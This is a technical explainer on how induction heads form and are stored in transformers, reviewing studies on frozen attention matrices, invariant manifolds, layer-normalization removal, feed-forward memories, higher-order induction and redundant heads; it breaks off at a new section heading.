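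Dong and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103) and educational web pages (Fineweb-edu) for 40,000 steps. The language-modelling columns give log perplexity, the average cross-entropy loss per token.

| Model | k-hop accuracy | Retrieval accuracy | Wikitext-103 loss | Fineweb-edu loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 99.89% | 100% | – | – |
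| Frozen queries and keys | 96.73% | 97.01% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random attention (MixiT) | 48.58% | 11.24% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

The model with frozen queries and keys came close to the standard one on both induction tasks. In a two-layer example, its attention maps show the usual circuit, with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer head that attends to the right value. MixiT scored 11% on retrieval, about the same as copying a random value from the sequence, which would be right 13% of the time. So attention has to depend on the tokens, but the matrices that compute the scores don't have to be trained.

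Freezing the queries and keys still hurt performance. In two-layer models with four heads, retrieval accuracy fell sooner than in the standard model as the number of pairs grew. The language-modelling loss was also higher, by 0.11 on Fineweb-edu and 0.29 on Wikitext-103. These losses measure prediction in general, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from weaker induction.

Dong and colleagues also tested memorization by training small two-layer models on 262,144 random pairs. The standard model recalled all of them, the model with frozen queries and keys recalled 69%, and the model with frozen feed-forward layers recalled only 19%. Freezing the feed-forward layers hardly affected induction, so induction and memorization depend on different parts of the network, as they do in the simplified model.

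Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of a bounded input sequence, as long as each output depends only on current or earlier tokens. The theorem allows as many heads as necessary, so it doesn't conflict with the lower bound on the size of one-layer transformers. It also doesn't show that training finds the right function. The experiments are better evidence for that.

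### Where the match is stored

How can a random key-query matrix recognize a repeated token? Write $K = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the second layer's key-query product. When the current token is $a$, a position preceded by $b$ gets the score

$$w_E(a)^\top K\, \Phi\, w_E(b).$$

The head works if this quantity is large for $a = b$ and small otherwise. Whether it does depends only on the product $K\Phi$ and the embeddings. In the simplified model, $\Phi$ is random and $K$ learns to undo it. If $K$ is random instead, $\Phi$ can learn to write each token in the form that $K$ already responds to.

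A narrow $K$ has no inverse, but $\Phi$ can be a multiple of $K^\top$. The score then compares the two tokens in a random subspace as wide as the head, with the same noise of about $1/\sqrt{d'}$ as before. The embeddings can also change to separate different tokens further in this subspace. Rotary encoding makes $K$ change with the distance between the two positions, so the match would have to rely on coordinates that rotate slowly, or on several heads that cover different distances.

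The embeddings can also help a frozen first-layer head find the previous token. Suppose that all token embeddings share a component $c$, and that $W_K c = R\, W_Q c$, where $R$ is the rotary rotation for one position. The part of the score that comes from $c$ then peaks one step back at every position. This condition gives $d'$ equations in the $d$ entries of $c$. In a model of width 1,024 with four heads, that is 256 equations in 1,024 unknowns, so there are many solutions. We can't tell from the attention maps of Dong and colleagues whether their models use this method, but the construction shows that trained embeddings are enough to turn a random head into a previous-token head.

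Even more of the network can stay random. According to Dong and colleagues, Zhong and Andreas (2024) solved several algorithmic tasks by training only the embeddings and the unembedding. But when Dong and colleagues used this approach to add ten-digit numbers, accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight.

These results make it harder to say that a particular matrix "stores" the match, because memory recall tests a matrix together with a set of vectors. In a model with frozen queries and keys, recall could rise from near zero to 100% while the key-query product stayed fixed, because the vectors $w_1(a)$ had moved. The more realistic variant of Bietti and colleagues has the same ambiguity, since training also changes its embeddings and value matrices. Rising recall in that variant shows that the matrices and vectors came to fit each other, but not which of them changed. In the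 simplified model the vectors are fixed, so a rise in recall does show that the matrix has changed.

### Training all the matrices at once

The experiments with temporarily frozen matrices already suggested that staging isn't essential. Bietti and colleagues found that $W_K^2$ learned more easily with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ did with $W_K^2$ frozen, but that training both together seemed to help. Late in joint training, $W_O^2$ and the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ began to compete, and both moved slightly away from their target memories, an effect that a staged proof would miss. Bietti and colleagues suggest that $W_F$ had started to use the induction head's output, which is part of its input.

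*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* mathematically analyzes joint training on a task where the model must recall an item's label from $N$ pairs. The two-layer model has merged key-query matrices and a trained output layer. Each layer concatenates its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the two don't overlap. There are no value matrices to train. For vectors of dimension $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights.

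The paper proves that training from zero uses only 19 dimensions of this space, however large $D$ is. If rotating all the items leaves the data distribution unchanged, each block of the average gradient must also be unchanged by every rotation, and only multiples of the identity have this property. Position vectors allow one more matrix, which links each item's position to its label's. Training therefore adjusts 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. The proof assumes that every step uses the whole data distribution and that the data have these rotational symmetries.

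In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. They control the first layer's attention from each label to the item before it, the matching in the second layer, and the output of the retrieved label. Together, these three operations form an induction head.

When only these three numbers were trained, the induction head emerged slightly sooner than before, so the other 16 were not needed for it to form.

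The paper's results on order and timing apply to these three numbers, with the other 16 fixed at zero. The paper counts a part as present when its number reaches ½. The match and the whole head each take time proportional to $N^2$ to appear, while the output part takes time proportional only to $N$.

These rates come from the same averaging as the three-step argument. The correct label makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of what the untrained second layer returns, so the output part's gradient is proportional to $1/N$. The match also depends on the first layer's mark, which averaging dilutes by another factor of order $N$, so the match's gradient is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once the output part and the match are learned, the first layer gets a strong gradient and learns quickly.

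This argument doesn't force the parts to train one at a time, so it is much better evidence for the order than the three-step theorem is. But it assumes that inputs are orthonormal, weights start at zero, training follows a continuous path, and the correct answer is always in the last pair. The model can't exploit the answer's fixed position because its position vectors are random in every sequence.

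The paper also reports that the final circuit forms in a more ordinary model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with separate query, key, value and output matrices, trained on the same kind of task with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. After training, a single pattern dominated each layer's weights, and together the patterns formed an induction head. This structure can therefore form without merging queries and keys or freezing values, at least on a small task. However, the theorem about order and time applies only to the restricted model.

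In the induction task, the previous-token head is learned last because copying the previous token is useless until a later layer can use the copy. Lavie and colleagues trained such a head directly, with the preceding token as the target, and it formed without a second layer, which suggests that the delay isn't due to the pattern being hard to learn. With softmax attention, the correct pattern appeared abruptly once the training set reached about 300 sequences. The head may be useful sooner in ordinary text, since the last two tokens together usually predict the next one better than the last token alone, so the order in a language model could be different.

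Lavie and colleagues also point out that a growth rate such as $N^2$ is compatible with a head appearing either suddenly or gradually.

### A surface that training does not leave

Musat and colleagues extend the symmetry argument to attention-only transformers with any number of layers and heads. Their tasks ask for the next token given a list of short blocks of tokens, and they include ordinary induction, k-hop induction and matches on several preceding tokens. For these tasks, there is a small set $\mathcal{S}$ of weight settings such that

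$$W \in \mathcal{S} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_W L(W)\right] \in \mathcal{S}.$$

A model that starts in $\mathcal{S}$ therefore stays there under gradient descent on the whole data distribution, which makes $\mathcal{S}$ an *invariant manifold*.

Each dimension of $\mathcal{S}$ is a simple operation. For two-token blocks, a head can attend to the same token, a token's memorized partner, the same position or the position one step back. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the first layer therefore has 4 dimensions. The second layer has 16, because its query and key can each use either the original embedding or the first head's output. The output layer has 8, for a total of 28.

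Learning concentrated on four dimensions of the weight space. Three form the induction head, and the fourth lets the model predict a token's memorized partner directly from that token, much like a global bigram. When Musat and colleagues forced the weights back onto these four dimensions after every step, training looked almost the same.

The fourth dimension was learned first, and it then slowed the other three. Once the model has memorized the usual partners, it makes almost no errors where those partners are correct, so these examples stop training the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens, which have no memorized partner, and let $f_v$ be the share of common tokens whose successor differs from the usual one. The induction head's gradient then shrinks by a factor of about

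$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v .$$

If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head gets about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise have. This reduction gives a quantitative reason for the delay Bietti and colleagues saw after the model learned global bigrams.

The theorem needs six assumptions, and ordinary language models depart from all of them:

| Assumption | Ordinary language model |
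|---|---|
| All common tokens are interchangeable, apart from their memorized partners | Tokens differ in frequency and in how they relate to others |
| Each block has its own random position offset | Positions run on without gaps |
| Rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence | Every token keeps its embedding |
| Embeddings are orthonormal and average to zero | Embeddings overlap, with an average cosine of 0.27 in GPT-2 small |
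| Query and key form one trained matrix | They are separate and narrow |
| Value and output matrices are fixed and write into separate, orthogonal subspaces | They train, and what they write overlaps |

Musat and colleagues call the fixed value maps the main simplification and only sketch how trained ones might fit in. Keeping all head outputs exactly orthogonal also requires the residual stream's width to grow exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, a token can take $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, and each path would need its own subspace. The theorem can therefore hold only approximately in a deep model.

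Zero weights lie in $\mathcal{S}$, but the random weights that models normally start from almost never do. The theorem would cover such a model only if training pulled its weights towards $\mathcal{S}$, and Musat and colleagues say in a footnote that they have not proved this. In their experiments, the weights of small randomly initialized transformers did move closer to $\mathcal{S}$ during training.

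## Missing layer normalization and nonlinear feed-forward layers

The simplified model has no layer normalization, and it uses a single matrix where ordinary transformers have a nonlinear feed-forward layer. Bietti and colleagues dropped normalization because its main benefit is stable training, which matters less in small models. Without these two components, a matrix responds separately to each vector in the residual stream. With normalization, how strongly the next matrix responds to one vector depends on everything else at that position. A nonlinear feed-forward layer also prevents separate responses, and it can produce an output specific to a combination of tokens.

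### What normalization does to a stored pair

Layer normalization takes the vector $x$ at one position, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Only the division is nonlinear. The neighbouring matrices can absorb the other steps, so Bietti and colleagues study the simpler version $\mathrm{LN}(x) = x / \lVert x \rVert$. They place it after a matrix $W$, which makes the logits $W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(Wx)$. The gradient is then

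$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\hat p(k \mid x) - p(k \mid x)}{\lVert Wx \rVert}\left(I - \frac{(Wx)(Wx)^\top}{\lVert Wx \rVert^2}\right) w_U(k)\, x^\top\right].$$

The prediction error and the outer product are the same as without normalization. The new bracket is a projection that removes the part of $w_U(k)$ parallel to the current output $Wx$. If $W$ already maps $x$ to a multiple of the right output vector, the term for that pair is zero.

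In the countries-and-capitals example, the memory returned twice the Paris vector for France and once the Tokyo vector for Japan. Normalization gives both outputs length 1, so the two right answers score equally. Another gradient step can't strengthen France–Paris and can only weaken wrong pairs such as France–Tokyo. Without normalization, France–Paris would keep growing because the model never gives Paris a probability of exactly 1, though the growth would slow over time.

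Bietti and colleagues expect normalization to stop stored pairs from growing too large and to give rare and frequent tokens similar weight. They don't test either prediction separately, and the second is only partly right. Suppose training has stored a frequent token's pair with strength 10 and a rare token's with strength 0.1, and the random starting weights add an unrelated vector of length 1 to each output. After normalization, the right answers score 0.995 and 0.10. The ratio between them has fallen from 100 to 10, but the rare token's output is still mostly noise from the starting weights.

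The simplified formula also has no gain, which limits the probability the model can assign to the correct character. With output vectors of length 1, no logit can exceed 1. If the correct character has a logit of 1 and the other 64 have logits of 0, its probability is only about 4%. A gain of 9 would raise this to 99%.

According to Bietti and colleagues, normalization matters only later in training. At random initialization, $Wx$ is nearly orthogonal to every output vector, so the projection removes almost nothing and the first gradient step is almost the same with or without normalization. In the three-step theorem, however, the matrices start at zero, so $Wx$ is zero and the formula divides by zero.

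### Normalization before the matrix

Most current language models normalize the input to each layer instead, as does the more realistic variant that Bietti and colleagues trained. For a matrix whose output goes straight to the unembedding, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\hat p(k \mid x) - p(k \mid x)\right) w_U(k)\, \mathrm{LN}(x)^\top\right].$$

This formula contains no projection, and neither prediction follows from it. The matrix is still an associative memory, now built from rescaled inputs, and the weights on its pairs can keep growing after training has stored them.

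The argument about early steps also needs a different basis, because the rescaling acts from the first step. In the simplified model, the early steps should still store nearly the same pairs as without normalization. Each first-layer input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so all inputs have a length of about 1.4, and dividing them by the same number is equivalent to changing the learning rate. In the second layer, the initially uniform attention adds a long vector only at the first few positions, so the input length is about 2 at position 1 and soon falls to about 1.4.

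Normalization has a larger effect once the previous-token head has formed. Each position then holds a sum of three vectors, such as $w_E(b) + p_2 + w_1(a)$, with a length of about 1.7. Dividing both the query and the key by this length cuts the matching score to a third, so the stored strength must be three times as large to give the same score. If another component adds an orthogonal vector of length 3 at position 2, the key's length before normalization doubles and the score halves again. In a linear memory, that vector would have no effect.

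Memory recall can't detect this change, because multiplying an input by a positive number never alters which partner scores highest.

GPT-2 and most later models also normalize once more, just before the unembedding. At that point the projection returns, but it removes the direction of the whole residual stream, which contains much more than one matrix's output. Suppose an induction head adds the right output vector with strength $s$ to three unrelated vectors of length 1. The right token's score is then

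$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 3}},$$

which is 0.5 at $s = 1$ and 0.985 at $s = 10$. The benefit of a further small increase in $s$ is about 130 times smaller at 10 than at 1. Final normalization therefore does limit growth, but only after the head's output dominates the stream.

### Removing normalization from trained models

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation in each normalization step of GPT-2 small with a fixed average, which makes the step linear. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair. Making the change gradually during further training on about 500 million tokens gave a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept normalization.

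In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The table shows the loss on web text after fine-tuning.

| Model | With normalization | Without normalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
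| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On a more varied collection of text, the XL model failed badly on a few sequences, which raised its mean loss to 130, although its median loss stayed close to the original's. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) fades normalization out smoothly instead of switching it off layer by layer. With only the final normalization left, losses were in the same range for all four model sizes.

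A fixed scale can work because the standard deviation is similar for most tokens, as Heimersheim notes. The main exceptions are the first token of a sequence and the marker that separates documents. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector reaches a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. After Baroni and colleagues removed normalization, the length of the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500.

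To estimate how much a head raises a token's logit, researchers often multiply the head's output by the unembedding and treat the final normalization scale as fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that in the original GPT-2 small, this estimate differed from the true effect by 49% on average. In a version without layer normalization, the error was zero because the readout is linear. This matters for induction heads because the same method can be used to test whether a head copies the token it attends to.

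Removing layer normalization did not improve the accuracy of another shortcut, which uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation, so the shortcut's errors must come mainly from other nonlinearities. The removal also made the models overconfident. Certain neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward layer normally regulate confidence through the final normalization, and they stopped having any effect.

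Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues measured induction heads directly, and the small differences in loss don't show whether the circuits survived. If 1% of tokens were predictable only by copying, and losing the ability to copy raised the loss on each of them by 4, the average loss would rise by 0.04, which is within the range in the table. There is some indirect evidence that the circuits did survive. Baroni and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two names and require the model to complete them with the right one, a task for which it uses induction heads among others. The gradient-based estimates of which layers and positions mattered were very similar with and without normalization.

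These models all learned their circuits with normalization in place, so the experiments don't show that it is irrelevant during training. Removing it often caused unstable gradients, so Baroni and colleagues added a penalty for differences in scale between positions, which trains the model to keep its vectors at similar lengths. An earlier version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 small but not for larger models. Baroni and colleagues expect training from scratch without normalization to work only for small language models, although they cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that replaces normalization with another function that limits large values. The removal results support leaving normalization out of a description of the finished circuit, but they don't show whether it affects the order or speed in which the circuit's parts form.

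### An answer for two tokens together

A linear memory can't store a special answer for "France and Japan", and the same limit applies to ordinary phrases. Consider two-word reviews, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative". "Not good" and "very bad" are negative, while "not bad" and "very good" are positive. After a previous-token head has run, the position of the second word holds vectors for both words. A linear memory gives the label "negative" a separate score for each word and adds them up, so

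$$s(\text{not, good}) + s(\text{very, bad}) = s(\text{not, bad}) + s(\text{very, good}).$$

Both sides of the equation contain the same four word scores. If "negative" scored 1 for each negative review and 0 for each positive one, the equation would become $2 = 0$. Neither more training nor wider embeddings can produce those scores.

A feed-forward layer can solve the problem with units that have a threshold. In the version that Bietti and colleagues describe, each unit stores the normalized sum of a set of vectors, here $u = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ for a pair of words. The unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$, which is zero unless the overlap $u^\top x$ exceeds the threshold $b$, and then writes a multiple of its output vector. One unit for "not good" and one for "very bad" are enough. With orthonormal word vectors, normalized inputs and $b = 0.75$, they give the following values:

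| Review | Overlap with "not good" | Overlap with "very bad" | Sum of the two units' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| very bad | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| not bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| very good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If both units write four times the output vector for "negative", that label scores 1 for the two negative reviews and 0 for the others.

The feed-forward layer's threshold relies on layer normalization to fix the scale of its input. If the vector for "not bad" were twice as long, its overlaps would be 1 and both units would respond.

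Thresholds also suppress interference. In a linear memory, thousands of small overlaps add up, whereas a threshold unit outputs zero for any overlap below its threshold. However, a memory with one unit for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would need about 77 million weights at a width of 768, compared with 590,000 for a single matrix. GPT-2 small has only 3,072 units per feed-forward layer, so each unit must take part in many associations. Bietti and colleagues leave open how training would build such a memory.

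Basic induction doesn't need feed-forward layers, because an attention score already multiplies a vector at one position by a vector at another, which is enough to check whether two single tokens are equal. Feed-forward layers become more useful when the model has to treat several tokens as one, as with a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

### Matching several earlier tokens

In a *Markov process of order $k$*, the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. If every sequence has its own random transition table, the model has to find earlier places where the same $k$ tokens occurred and count which tokens followed. A *$k$th-order induction head* gives its highest attention to the positions right after those matches. A first-order head ($k = 1$) is enough for the trigger task.

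Attention alone can match the last $k$ tokens with enough heads or layers. In *Transformers on Markov data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) describe a two-layer model with $k$ heads in the first layer, each of which copies the token a different number of steps back. The second layer scores each position by how many of the $k$ tokens match, so a complete match always scores highest. They also prove that one head per layer is enough if the depth grows like $\log_2 k$, because each layer doubles the number of tokens that a position holds information about.

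With layer normalization, three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$. The first layer averages the last $k$ tokens with weights that double at each step back, which gives each possible string a different vector. The second layer computes the same average for the tokens before each position, and the third layer compares the two averages.

The comparison relies on normalization. In a two-token string, the older token has weight 2 and the newer one has weight 1. The coordinates are the total weights of "a" and "b", so the string "a b" becomes $(2, 1)$. The table compares it with all four possible strings.

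| Earlier string | Vector | Inner product with "a b" | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.00 |
| a a | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.89 |
| b a | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.80 |
| b b | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.45 |

Without normalization, the wrong string "a a" scores higher than the exact match because its vector is longer. After normalization, only the vector's direction affects the score, so the exact match scores higher. The feed-forward layer in this construction passes the relevant vector to the normalization step, and its threshold does not perform the match.

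The margin between an exact match and a near match is tiny for long strings. If a string has eight different tokens and an earlier string differs from it only in the token with the smallest weight, the earlier string's normalized score is about 0.99995. The model would have to multiply the scores by about 100,000 to give an exact match 100 times as much attention as this near match. The theorem allows this, but a trained model seems unlikely to use quite the same method.

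*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the depth further, to two layers. With two heads in the first layer, one can encode the string ending at the current position while the other encodes the string just before it, and the second layer can compare them. The paper then proves that two layers with one head each are enough for every $k$, in an architecture with both normalization and feed-forward layers. These results concern what the weights can represent. The paper's proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only $k = 1$ and a simplified model.

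| Layers | Heads in the first layer | Normalization used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $k$ | No |
| Grows like $\log_2 k$ | 1 | No |
| 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |

Trained models also do well with few heads. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer and found that two-layer models could learn order 4 and three-layer models order 8, the highest they tried. Edelman and colleagues had earlier reported that their single-head models did no better than order 1. Longer training and the extra components are both likely reasons for the difference.

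Rajaraman and colleagues prove that an attention-only model with one head per layer can't form a $k$th-order induction head with two layers if $k \ge 4$, or with three layers if $k \ge 6$. The proof assumes that attention in all but the last layer depends only on position. Their trained models exceeded these limits, which suggests that normalization or the feed-forward layers helped. But the experiments didn't remove either component separately, and the early layers might also have violated the assumption by attending to particular tokens.

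Neither component removes the need for a second layer. For sequences of length $T$ over three symbols, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with $H$ heads, width $d$ and $p$ bits of precision can make accurate third-order predictions only if

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge \frac{T}{3}.$$

This holds even with normalization and a feed-forward layer.

### Which layers store global associations

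In 2024, Chen, Bruna and Bietti proposed that feed-forward layers learn associations that hold across the training data, while attention layers handle predictions from context. They found similar differences in their experiments with a noise token and in pretrained models from the Pythia family.

Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer learns faster than attention because it receives the current token at full strength from the start, while attention is initially uniform and mostly adds noise.

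Later results support only part of this division. Freezing the feed-forward layers in Dong and colleagues' models hurt memorization far more than induction, but Ravfogel and colleagues' models stored facts in their embeddings. Musat and colleagues' attention-only model also learned the token usually paired with each token before it formed an induction head, so the tendency to learn global associations first doesn't depend on a feed-forward layer to store them.

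Feed-forward layers can also contribute to predictions from context. In the trigger task with random triggers, Bietti and colleagues observed that their model often followed the induction head when the retrieved token was an unusual successor, but tended to rely on the global bigram when it was a usual one.

This behaviour is sensible. Suppose that five of the 65 characters are triggers, chosen uniformly, and that "a" has occurred once, followed by "o". The chance that "a" is a trigger is about 56% if "o" normally follows "a" 0.1% of the time, but 0.4% if "o" normally follows it 30% of the time. The best prediction would add 7.2 to the global logit of "o" in the first case and about 0.01 in the second.

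The target memories add the same amount for a retrieved token whatever the current token is, so they can't adjust for particular pairs of retrieved and current tokens. A nonlinear feed-forward layer after the induction head can use both tokens and store a correction for the pair. In a trained transformer, the final prediction may therefore depend on an interaction between attention and feed-forward layers that the simplified model leaves out.

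### Extending the invariant manifold

Musat and colleagues write that their theorem about the invariant manifold extends naturally to models with layer normalization and feed-forward layers. Their original proof relies on the fact that relabelling the input's tokens or shifting their positions leaves the task the same. For the proof to still hold, each new component must *commute* with these changes, meaning that the result is the same whether the change comes before or after the component.

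Normalization by length preserves the symmetry because both changes rotate the embedding space, and rotations don't alter a vector's length. Learned gains and biases can break the symmetry, so Musat and colleagues restrict them to a special form.

The argument for feed-forward layers is weaker. It assumes that their weights are restricted and that their hidden units are divided into one group for tokens and another for positions. Musat and colleagues justify this structure with an extension to trainable value matrices, which they call a sketch.

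Musat and colleagues' extension to feed-forward layers also has a gap. They treat shifting positions as if it only swapped coordinates, as relabelling tokens does. A function such as ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, gives the same result before or after a swap. But shifting positions rotates pairs of coordinates, and ReLU doesn't commute with rotation. For example, rotating $(1, 0)$ by half a turn and then applying ReLU gives $(0, 0)$, while applying ReLU first and then rotating gives $(-1, 0)$. The extension might still hold for feed-forward layers that ignore positions, but they don't prove it for feed-forward layers in general.

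## One head per layer and two layers

The simplified model has one head in each of its two layers, so the previous-token head has to be in layer 1 and the induction head in layer 2. When recall rises in one of the matrices, we therefore know which operation has formed. With more heads or layers, the same circuit can form in many places, or in several at once.

A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has

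$$H^2\, \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

pairs of heads in different layers, and any of these pairs could become the circuit. The simplified model has 1 such pair, a two-layer model with four heads per layer has 16, and GPT-2 small has 9,504. Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has 507,904.

### Sharing a role between heads

Several heads can also share one role. The outputs of the heads in a layer add up, so if they all attend to the same position, the prediction depends only on the sum $\sum_h W_O^h W_V^h$. Training can divide the output memory among the heads in any proportion, and could even store the pair for "a" in one head and the pair for "b" in another.

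Matching is harder to split between heads, because each head has its own softmax. A match strength of 10 is enough for one head to focus on the right one of 256 positions, but two heads with a strength of 5 would each give that position only 37% of their attention. Each head therefore needs a strong match for the tokens it handles.

In a separate experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer. In its attention maps, one first-layer head accounts for most of the attention to the previous token, while the second-layer heads share the induction behaviour. The maps show where each head attends but not how much it adds to the prediction, so one second-layer head could still matter far more than the others.

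Bietti and colleagues warn that a mechanism may appear in different heads or layers from one training run to the next. Even within a layer, the numbering of heads is arbitrary, since swapping two heads leaves the model's output unchanged. Averaging the recall of "head 2" over several runs would therefore combine scores from unrelated matrices.

### Redundant induction heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, measured what each head contributes in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. After training, they switched off different sets of second-layer heads:

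| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except the strongest | About 98% |
| Only the strongest | 98% |
| Only the third strongest | 75% |

Guessing between the two labels in the sequence would give 50% accuracy. Removing any single head other than the strongest had almost no effect. Removing heads one at a time therefore makes seven of them look useless and the strongest look nearly useless, even though those seven can solve the task together. The heads' contributions also added up. When Singh and colleagues switched heads on in order of strength, the loss fell with each one, even if they kept the strongest head off.

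A model with one head per layer has no backup heads. Musat and colleagues' two-layer model had 77% accuracy on pairs that it could learn only from context. Keeping only two of the induction head's three components reduced that accuracy to 5% or less.

One second-layer head is enough to learn the task, and extra heads mainly speed up learning. When Singh and colleagues kept only one of the eight second-layer heads on throughout training, it learned the task more slowly, whichever head they chose. Training the strongest head with just one other brought the loss curve close to that of the full model.

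Later heads might form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence is mixed. Another head was right on 56% of the sequences that the strongest head got wrong by itself, compared with 65% of all sequences, so these sequences were probably just harder. However, when Singh and colleagues gave every head perfect attention, the strongest head made its few copying errors mostly on two of the five labels, which two other heads almost never got wrong.

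### Many-to-many wiring

Three first-layer heads in this model attended to the previous token. To find out which induction heads they supplied, Singh and colleagues tested one previous-token head with one induction head at a time, turning all the other heads off but keeping the second layer's value vectors as they were in the full model. One previous-token head could supply each of the three strongest induction heads, another could supply the two strongest, and the third could supply only the strongest. The best pair reached 90% accuracy. When Singh and colleagues removed one first-layer head at a time, only one of the three appeared to matter.

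We can write this wiring in the theory's terms. Each first-layer head $h$ remaps the previous token with its own matrix $\Phi_h = W_O^{1,h} W_V^{1,h}$, and the key-query matrix of induction head $g$ can store a match for each of these marks:

$$W_K^{2,g} = \sum_h \beta_{gh} \sum_k w_E(k)\, \left(\Phi_h\, w_E(k)\right)^\top .$$

The numbers $\beta_{gh}$ describe the wiring between heads, and the simplified model has only one of them. If three previous-token heads attend to the right place, their strengths add in the matching score. If each has a strength of 4 and there are 256 positions, the induction head puts 99.8% of its attention on the right position. Removing one previous-token head lowers this to 92%, and removing two lowers it to 18%.

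The other five first-layer heads had a role that the simplified model lacks. Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads while holding either the second layer's attention or its values at their normal settings:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer attention held | Accuracy with second-layer values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
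| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affect only where the second layer attends, as the theory assumes, while the other five heads affect what it copies. A one-head first layer could hardly help with copying, because its only head attends to the previous token. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token throughout training, the model learned much more slowly. They suspect this happened because the copying part lacked the input that the other heads normally provide.

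They also tried to identify the connections between the layers from the weights alone, by measuring how strongly each first-layer output matrix overlaps with the second layer's key and value matrices. This revealed the main connections but was much noisier than the removal experiments. The overlap score measures the overall size of a connection, so testing for particular stored pairs might work better.

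### Three circuits in three layers

Extra layers can make induction circuits compete. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, in which any two layers can form an induction circuit. In the table, P is attention to the previous token, M is the match and O is the output of the copied token. For example, M12 is a match in layer 2 that reads the marks written by layer 1.

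| Layers used | Previous token | Match | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | P1 | M12 | O2 |
| 1 and 3 | P1 | M13 | O3 |
| 2 and 3 | P2 | M23 | O3 |

Several thousand models started training with M12 and M23 at random strengths between 0 and 0.6 and everything else at zero. The winner in each trained model was the circuit that gave the lowest loss when it was the only one kept.

A large M23 favoured the circuit in layers 2 and 3, as expected if the component that starts largest decides the outcome. On the same assumption, a large M12 would favour the circuit in layers 1 and 2, but this prediction failed. A larger M12 seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't contain M12, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both a large M12 and a large M23.

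Starting size is a poor guide because a component's growth depends on the components it works with. Suppose that each circuit's strength is the product of its three components. P1 then grows at a rate proportional to

$$M_{12}\, O_2 + M_{13}\, O_3,$$

since both matches can use its marks. A large M12 makes P1 grow early, and P1 then helps M13 to grow. Musat and colleagues accordingly describe the two circuits that share P1 as cooperating, and the boundary between the starting values that lead to one or the other is not sharp.

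The circuit in layers 2 and 3 has sharp boundaries with both of the others. In this circuit, layer 2 attends to the previous token, whereas in the circuit in layers 1 and 2, it does the matching. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large M23 strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which inhibits the one in layers 1 and 3 and so allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to dominate.

This explanation fits their map of winners, and they think the training curves of 12 runs support it, but they don't derive it. Sharing a component can't be enough for cooperation, because the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and the circuit in layers 2 and 3 share O3 and still have a sharp boundary between them.

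Musat and colleagues also restricted the experiment heavily by keeping the value matrices fixed and moving the weights back onto the seven components in the table after every step. An ordinary model starts with random amounts of every component and usually has several heads per layer, so its boundaries may be less sharp. But the result shows that the data and architecture don't always determine which layer does which job.

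### Removing heads from larger models

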